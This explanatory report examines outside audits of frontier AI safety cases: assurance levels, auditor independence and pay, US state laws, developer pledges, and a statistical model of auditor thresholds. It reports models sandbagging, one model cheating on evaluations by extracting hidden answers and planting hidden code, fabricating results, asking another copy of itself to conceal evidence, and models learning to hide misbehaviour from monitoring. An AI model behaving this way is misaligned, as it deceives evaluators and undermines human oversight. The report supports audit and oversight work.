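Transocean's incident rate was accurate but was a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. A good safety case avoids this problem because its writers have to name the hazard, explain why their evidence bears on it and list their assumptions. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, now write safety cases for some of their models. Outsiders have begun to examine these cases, but none of the laws and pledges described below requires a developer to get an outsider's certificate before releasing a model.

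### What an outsider can do with a safety case

A developer may claim that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages of work behind such a claim. The developer first tests the model's abilities, such as how well it handles the laboratory steps that experts regard as the main obstacle to making a weapon. If the model stays below a set threshold, the safety case can rest on those tests. If it crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer then tests the safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore inflate the reported safety level by understating what the model can do or overstating how well the safeguards work.

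An outside party can run its own tests, review the developer's evidence, or certify the developer's conclusion. So far, "certification" has referred only to the third.

New tests can expose dangers that the developer's methods missed, but a good result is hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results seldom reveal much about other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. In the running case, lower accuracy would mean a larger standard deviation for the auditor's scores.

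A reviewer can instead repeat some of the developer's tests, check that they measure the right thing, or follow the argument step by step. The Frontier Model Forum lists common flaws in such arguments, including selective use of favourable results and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Either flaw could be an honest mistake or deliberate inflation. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results fall close to a threshold, which seems sensible because many of the false readings in Gujarat were just below the legal limit. But a reviewer who sees only documents can learn how the developer designed its safeguards without learning how they work in practice.

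The Forum also describes outside experts who help a developer design its tests. None of the roles it describes is certification, and its report explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and the Forum advises giving assessors only the information they need.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something much closer to certification. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by outsiders who have deep and secure access to non-public information. They verify the developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit should cover the whole company, because a developer may run riskier models internally than the one it shows the auditor. The safeguards on the public version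 also stop mattering if someone steals the model.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs below are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What he could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
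| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; $1 million or more | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs; problems in areas he did not sample |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Computing records show no hidden training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
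| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. He may find an honest mistake or an obvious gap, but he is unlikely to catch a manager who deliberately inflates her safety case. At AAL-2, he can catch a company that reports only its favourable results. He also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could.

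Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable. One of their first examples is a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and, at best, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

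These levels describe audit effort, not strictness. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted criteria for how much evidence is enough. They suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

They do propose that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds information without a good reason, a strict rule that financial auditors also follow. But they expect companies to get a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. A first refusal would then often lead the company to fix the problems, whereas in the running case it is final.

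### Access, payment and oversight

The Forum disagrees most clearly with Brundage and colleagues about access. The Forum recommends the minimum necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want access to grow with the level of assurance, eventually including the model's internal workings, training records, decision logs and private interviews with staff. To limit leaks, auditors could work on the company's premises or on secured devices. The testing environment should prevent the company from watching the tests, and the company should promise not to train its models on them. Otherwise a good score might only show that the company had prepared the model for the test.

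Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee must never depend on his findings. They don't think this is enough, since he may still hope for more work or continued access. Insurers could pay him instead, or a regulator could pay him from a common pool, much as the researchers in Gujarat did. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between the alternatives, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

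The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. An auditor paid equally by six developers, and by no one else, would get about 17 per cent of his income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

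They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It would set standards and accredit auditors, and it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations of the rules.

Brundage and colleagues worry that liability could deter auditors from examining the most dangerous systems, because auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow best practice. How well this works would depend on how demanding "best practice" is, since an auditor with nothing to lose from a false certification has less reason to check carefully.

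### What the law requires

By December 2026, American states had begun to regulate AI audits, but the first mandatory audits were still more than a year away. The table compares the main rules and the White House accord.

| | Who picks and pays the auditor? | What happens if he refuses to certify? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer publishes the findings, and the attorney general can sue over violations | The developer |
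| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nothing automatic | Nobody, merely for missing a standard |
| EU code of practice | A developer that signs the code has to find an evaluator | The code requires an evaluation, not a certificate | The developer, under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | The developer picks; funding remains open | Nothing enforceable | Nobody, under the accord itself |

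In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to enact a law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an audit every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

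The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties on catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish a framework for managing this risk and must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. The audit therefore covers inflated safety claims, although the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

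However, the developer writes the framework, so it largely sets the standard it is judged by. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers' existing frameworks often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high, and that claims about safeguards are often vague. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed its framework even if the framework required very little.

An unfavourable audit does not stop the developer from releasing a model. The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit would therefore risk a fine about as large as the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who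 certifies a false claim, and does not provide for anyone to repeat the audit.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to develop, by January 2028, a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and must consider misrepresentations in audit reports and conflicts of interest. Unlike Illinois, California does not make audits compulsory, but its scheme includes a sanction for bad auditors, which Illinois lacks.

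The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the law, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer that expects a refusal can avoid asking for an audit. Its main legal reason to ask for one is that, if someone sues over harm from its system, the court can take into account that an audit took place under a recognised standard. The audit is relevant but not conclusive, so a certificate would not protect a developer whose safety case turned out to be wrong.

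The governor signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. A March 2026 draft prohibited conflicts of interest and assigned a state agency to handle reports of auditors' misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. California's earlier law on frontier developers and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, do not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* identifies this as the biggest difference between them and the Illinois act.

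The European Union's requirement comes from a voluntary code of practice, which Meta and Chinese developers had not signed at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, and in return the EU presumes that they comply with its AI Act. But the duty applies only as far as a signatory can find qualified evaluators. This exception could matter a good deal, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at that time.

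The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further in one respect, because Meta signed it, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to NPR, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the promise is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it was still unclear who would fund these auditors, what they could see and who they would report to.

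### What became of the pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement from October in which six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly object to them.

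Anthropic requires evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR also withholds its evaluation team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Other evaluators work under weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish its findings. If SecureBio publishes nothing, readers therefore cannot assume it found nothing wrong.

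Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The evaluation fee may matter little to a firm of Accenture's size, but the joint business gives it another reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

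OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It says that their work will complement its own safety cases and will initially concentrate on models in training and internal use. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months examining four claims:

- Training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions.
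- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This agreement comes closest to certification because these claims fit together like the parts of a safety case and Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

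Apollo is sending a team of six. Brundage and colleagues put its total staff at about 15 to 20 people at the end of 2025, so one client may be occupying a large share of them.

The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader assessment. Transluce, another nonprofit, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which the Frontier Model Forum would call supplementing the developer's expertise.

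thezvi, a commentator on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The assessors are there for only a short time, cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which thezvi considers plausible because the accord promised much less.

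Staff may also be wary of speaking to assessors. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, interviews would be less useful if employees were afraid to speak, and an AAL-2 auditor needs those interviews to find out whether a company follows its written policies.

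### What managers stand to gain

Much less is known about the pay of the managers behind these safety cases. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in frontier AI hold equity in the companies, which they raise as a conflict of interest for auditors. They recommend that lead auditors not directly own shares in a company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any shares they own in it.

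Equity gives managers an interest in the auditor's decision even if their contracts have no safety terms. Suppose a manager owns shares worth $20 million, and a refusal would delay a new model and reduce the company's value by 2 per cent. A certificate is then worth $400,000 to her, which is her s in the running case. Doubling her holding would double s. Many of these companies are private, so she may not be able to sell quickly, and she would then also share in the loss if an accident soon followed.

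A bonus could also depend directly on a safety result. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. This covers the company's security in general, not specifically the claims in an AI safety case. The US disclosure rules that Ferri and colleagues studied apply to public companies, so a private developer need not publish its executives' bonus targets.

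The Illinois act does not explicitly require developers to disclose managers' pay incentives or auditors to examine them. By contrast, an auditor of a public company's accounts has to read the executives' pay contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors find out what incentives people had when writing a company's documents, which would be a reason for AI auditors to ask for pay contracts too.

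## What do the models predict for audits of AI safety cases?

The formulas in the earlier models depend on four quantities: what the manager gains from a certificate, the loss from refusing one, the chance that someone later discovers an error, and how well the tests separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Each has a rough counterpart at an AI developer. Most of the models describe profit reports, so their predictions for AI safety are extrapolations.

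### The four quantities at an AI developer

For the people who decide on a release, s is mostly a gain on their shares and seldom a safety bonus. After Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If a refusal delayed a model and cut the share price by 2 per cent, the figure invented earlier, each founder would lose $400 million on paper. In the running case, where v is $200,000, a manager with that much at stake would always inflate the reported safety level unless fewer than one inflated report in 2,000 got past the auditor.

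But v would not stay at $200,000, because shareholders also lose if a false safety case is discovered. If discovery would cut the share price by 20 per cent, a one-in-ten chance of it cancels the 2 per cent gain. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder planned to sell only about $250 million of shares in the listing. Nearly all of their wealth therefore remained exposed to later bad news. This makes shares less dangerous than a bonus of the same size, but managers who hold them still don't bear any harm to strangers that does not lower the share price.

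The chance of later exposure, f, depends on the claim. Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test what it can do, so an understated ability may soon become obvious. Outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside the company. A flawed safeguard against a rare kind of attack may also look sound for years.

Anthropic's claim about its own research illustrates what a later check involves. In August 2026 the company stated that AI had not yet sped up its work enough to fit two years of progress into one. It plans to have stronger security and monitoring by that point. It invited METR to examine the claim, and METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive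 self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the two-years-in-one point, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This does not prove that the August statement was inflated, because METR's estimate is for October, covers only easily measured tasks and has a wide range.

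Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In Ewert and Wagenhofer's model, a public body sets f and the manager cannot opt out. In this case the developer had to invite the check, so f may be lowest for the developers with the most to hide.

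A refusal can make the developer miss a launch date and the auditor lose a client. The auditor's loss, φ, need not be money. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but that developers give it access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that loses its access cannot do the next assessment. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence, because Redwood depends on them very little. Redwood's φ is therefore probably lower than METR's.

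A low φ may also have a drawback. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, which concerns financial audits, finds that when managers are keen to inflate their reports, an auditor who loses less by refusing may give them vaguer guidance overall. AI developers still have few settled standards to follow, so vague guidance could leave an honest developer unsure what to fix.

### What weaker tests cost

The fourth quantity, the quality of the tests, may matter most. In the running case, safe systems scored 2 on average and unsafe ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the tests are weaker and safe systems average only 1. A score of x is then e^(x − ½) times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If a false certification is still four times as bad as a false refusal, the auditor's best threshold is

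t = ½ + ln(4b)

When the rate of inflation b is 0.6, the auditor's threshold is 1.38, close to the 1.44 he used with the better tests. He certifies about 8.5 per cent of inflated reports, compared with 7.5 per cent before. But the average safe system now scores below the threshold, so he refuses about 65 per cent of accurate reports instead of 29 per cent.

The next table compares better tests with a stricter auditor. The lenient auditor counts false certifications and false refusals equally, perhaps because he fears losing the client. The table covers 1,000 systems, which produce 500 accurate reports and 300 inflated ones. In the last column, each false certification counts as 4 and each false refusal as 1.

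| Tests | Auditor | False certifications | False refusals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Lenient | 151 | 78 | 682 |
| Weaker | Best threshold | 25 | 323 | 423 |
| Better | Lenient | 68 | 52 | 324 |
| Better | Best threshold | 23 | 143 | 235 |

Compared with the first row, making the auditor stricter cuts the harm to 423, while keeping him lenient but giving him better tests cuts it to 324. Better tests may therefore reduce harm more than a stricter auditor does.

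This conclusion depends on the weight of 4. If a false certification is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the first row's harm is about 15,000. Better tests alone would reduce it to about 7,000, but an auditor with weak tests could reduce it to 500 by refusing almost everything. When a false certification could be that harmful, strictness has to take priority, and the quality of the tests then determines whether any safe system gets a certificate.

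The table also assumes that b stays at 0.6. If the bonus stays at $1.59 million instead, every manager with an unsafe system inflates the report when the auditor is lenient. Total harm is then about 400 with the better tests, only slightly less than the roughly 430 with the stricter auditor. The comparison also excludes the price of the tests.

Weaker tests also give the manager less reason to make her system safe. With the better tests and a bonus of $1.59 million, a safe system is worth $1.10 million more to her than an unsafe one. With the weaker tests, the difference is about $500,000, because most safe systems fail.

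Real AI tests can be at least this weak. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is roughly a factor of two. A model at a safety limit and one with twice the time horizon would then be only about one standard deviation apart, as in the weak-test example. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, so that gap is about four months of progress.

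In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Running more tests, the remedy in the earlier threshold example, helps only if the tests' errors are independent. Tests can share a flaw, for example if the model recognises all of them as tests. Suppose a shared flaw causes half of the variance in each test's errors. Even an unlimited number of tests could separate the averages by only 1.4 standard deviations, and the auditor would still refuse about 46 per cent of accurate reports when b is 0.6. Different kinds of evidence, such as a record of how the model behaved in ordinary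 use, may be more useful than further tests of the same kind.

### How should an auditor count cheating?

A June 2026 evaluation shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the final tests would check.

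METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally uses the first rule, but it did not consider any of these results robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

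Whether a rule is strict depends on what the developer wants to prove. If it wants to advertise the model as a capable programmer, counting cheating as failure is strict. If it wants to show in a safety case that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the same rule is lenient. For example, if a safety case required a time horizon below 50 hours, the model would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two. Neither extreme is obviously right, because a model that steals an answer has not done the task but has shown a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere.

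The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how developers compete for high scores on this measure. This competition may discourage them from understating a model's abilities in a safety case, at least where customers and auditors see the same score.

All three figures measure capability, not safety. A model may behave well or badly whatever its time horizon. METR focused on capability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

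METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor with an uninformative score likewise has to rely on the initial odds, which depend partly on how far he trusts the manager. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI admitted in its own documentation that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results. That admission is some reason to trust OpenAI.

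The evaluation fell short of an independent audit. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

An auditor must also decide how strict to be when evidence is missing. Buck asks whether an assessor should give a developer a bad score for withholding information or make a best guess. If the assessor guesses, a developer that is worse than expected benefits from staying silent. A bad score avoids this, but people who know the company may dismiss it as ill-informed. Some people at Google DeepMind reacted this way when AI Lab Watch, which rates developers, marked Google down on security for disclosing little.

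Suppose developers' true security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an assessor gives 50 to any developer that discloses nothing. Developers below 50 then stay silent. Their average is 25, so the assessor should lower the score for silence to 25, which leads those between 25 and 50 to disclose. This repeats until the score for silence reaches zero. But if half of all developers have a good reason for secrecy that is unrelated to their security score, the score for silence stops falling at about 41. The best penalty for silence therefore depends on how often developers have a good reason for secrecy. They have much less excuse for silence if the assessor can inspect sensitive material under secure conditions.

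### When training rewards the AI system for its score

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems, can create a problem similar to the one created by the manager's pay. If the reward includes a safety score, training favours any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not it makes the system safer.

An AI system in training faces an incentive of the same form as the manager's. The reward corresponds to s, the chance that the scoring misses a false good result corresponds to β, and v measures how hard it is for training to produce behaviour that only looks safe. A larger reward or a weaker test should make such behaviour more common. Unlike the manager, the system has no salary or legal liability, so fines and clawbacks can affect it only by giving the developer a reason to train and test it differently.

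A safety case can be wrong even if the manager is honest. Suppose 30 per cent of unsafe systems do well on the developer's own tests because they learned how to pass during training, and their managers report the results in good faith. The auditor then receives as many wrong reports as if managers had been inflating at a rate of 0.3. A penalty for lying would not reduce their number, though a penalty for careless testing might.

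METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The evaluation did not measure how much the model's behaviour differs outside tests. But a model that can recognise a test could behave differently during one, which weakens any safety case that relies on test behaviour alone.

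METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models show much less of it, METR could become more worried, since those models may have learned to hide it. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a dangerous tendency and tests reveal it in 45 of them. Of the 55 models with a clean result, 5 (9 per cent) are dangerous. Developers then train against the tendency, which removes it from 25 of the 50 models and teaches the other 25 to hide it, so the tests catch only 5. Now 95 models have a clean result, and 20 of them (21 per cent) are dangerous. A model with a clean result is more than twice as likely to be dangerous as before, even though training halved the number of dangerous models.

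An auditor who knew this would become stricter as the test results improved. He would also want to know whether the developer had trained the model against the evidence he was using. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions there. METR added that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

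### Where the models fit badly

A single score is a crude summary of safety. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The threshold model can represent these as four tests, but each extra test adds another chance of refusing a safe system. If the auditor refuses 29 per cent of safe systems on each test independently, 74 per cent of fully safe systems fail at least one. To keep the overall figure at 29 per cent, he has to lower each threshold from 1.44 to 0.60. He would then approve about 21 per cent of inflated reports if the system fell short on only one risk, compared with 7.5 per cent with a single test. An auditor who covers more risks therefore needs better tests for each, or has to accept more mistakes.

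Safety can also change after certification. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and people find new uses for them. They propose that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. None of the threshold examples includes such a change, so their error rates apply at best to the version the auditor tested.

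Rare and irreversible failures are harder to handle. At a weight of 100, with a bonus of $1.59 million, the auditor refuses 92 per cent of accurate reports with the weaker tests, compared with 58 per cent with the better ones. But no finite weight is right for a loss that nothing could make up for, and in that case the formula implies only that he should never certify. He also cannot learn his error rates from experience, because even one catastrophic failure is too many. To be 95 per cent sure that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, he would need about 3,000 uses without one.

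A refusal, by contrast, is often reversible, so false refusals do less harm than in the running case, which justifies a stricter auditor. But letting developers try again gives unsafe systems more chances to pass. If 7.5 per cent of inflated reports pass each time and the errors are independent, a developer that submits the same system five times has a 32 per cent chance of getting it certified. The auditor should therefore ask what has changed since the last refusal and take the earlier evidence into account.

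Auditors are scarce too. METR has about 30 people, according to The Indian Express. In Ewert and Wagenhofer's model, scarcity would appear as a high k, the cost of looking, which reduces the auditor's effort for any given amount of inflation. Designing better tests takes a good deal of expert time, and AI has not yet removed this constraint. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Short-staffed auditors may therefore raise thresholds, which takes no staff, where better evidence would do more good. Scarcity may partly offset the pressure of having so few clients, since a developer cannot easily replace an auditor it dislikes.

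Finally, many people at AI developers care about safety for its own sake, which the running case ignores. Suppose inflating a report for certain would trouble the manager's conscience as much as losing m dollars. Her rate of inflation becomes

b = (sβ − m)/v

or zero if m is at least sβ. With a bonus of $1.59 million and an auditor who certifies 7.5 per cent of inflated reports, she is completely honest if m is about $120,000 or more. With $400 million at stake and the same auditor, m would have to be $30 million. If the auditor trusted her and certified everything, it would have to equal the whole amount at stake. Conscience and strictness therefore work together, because a strict auditor makes honesty less expensive.

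Anthropic has built some of this concern into its structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests with its social mission, and a separate trust can appoint four of its seven directors. But NPR reports that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agrees. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees over whether to delay a model for extra safety tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing the company to host outside evaluators, but not committing it to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. On that reading, the company does care about safety, but competition limits what it will give up for it.

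Well-meaning managers can also make mistakes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safeguards may prove inadequate and that it may fail to identify which capabilities need restricting. A sincere manager who has misjudged her system submits the same favourable report as a lying one, so the auditor needs equally strong evidence before certifying either.
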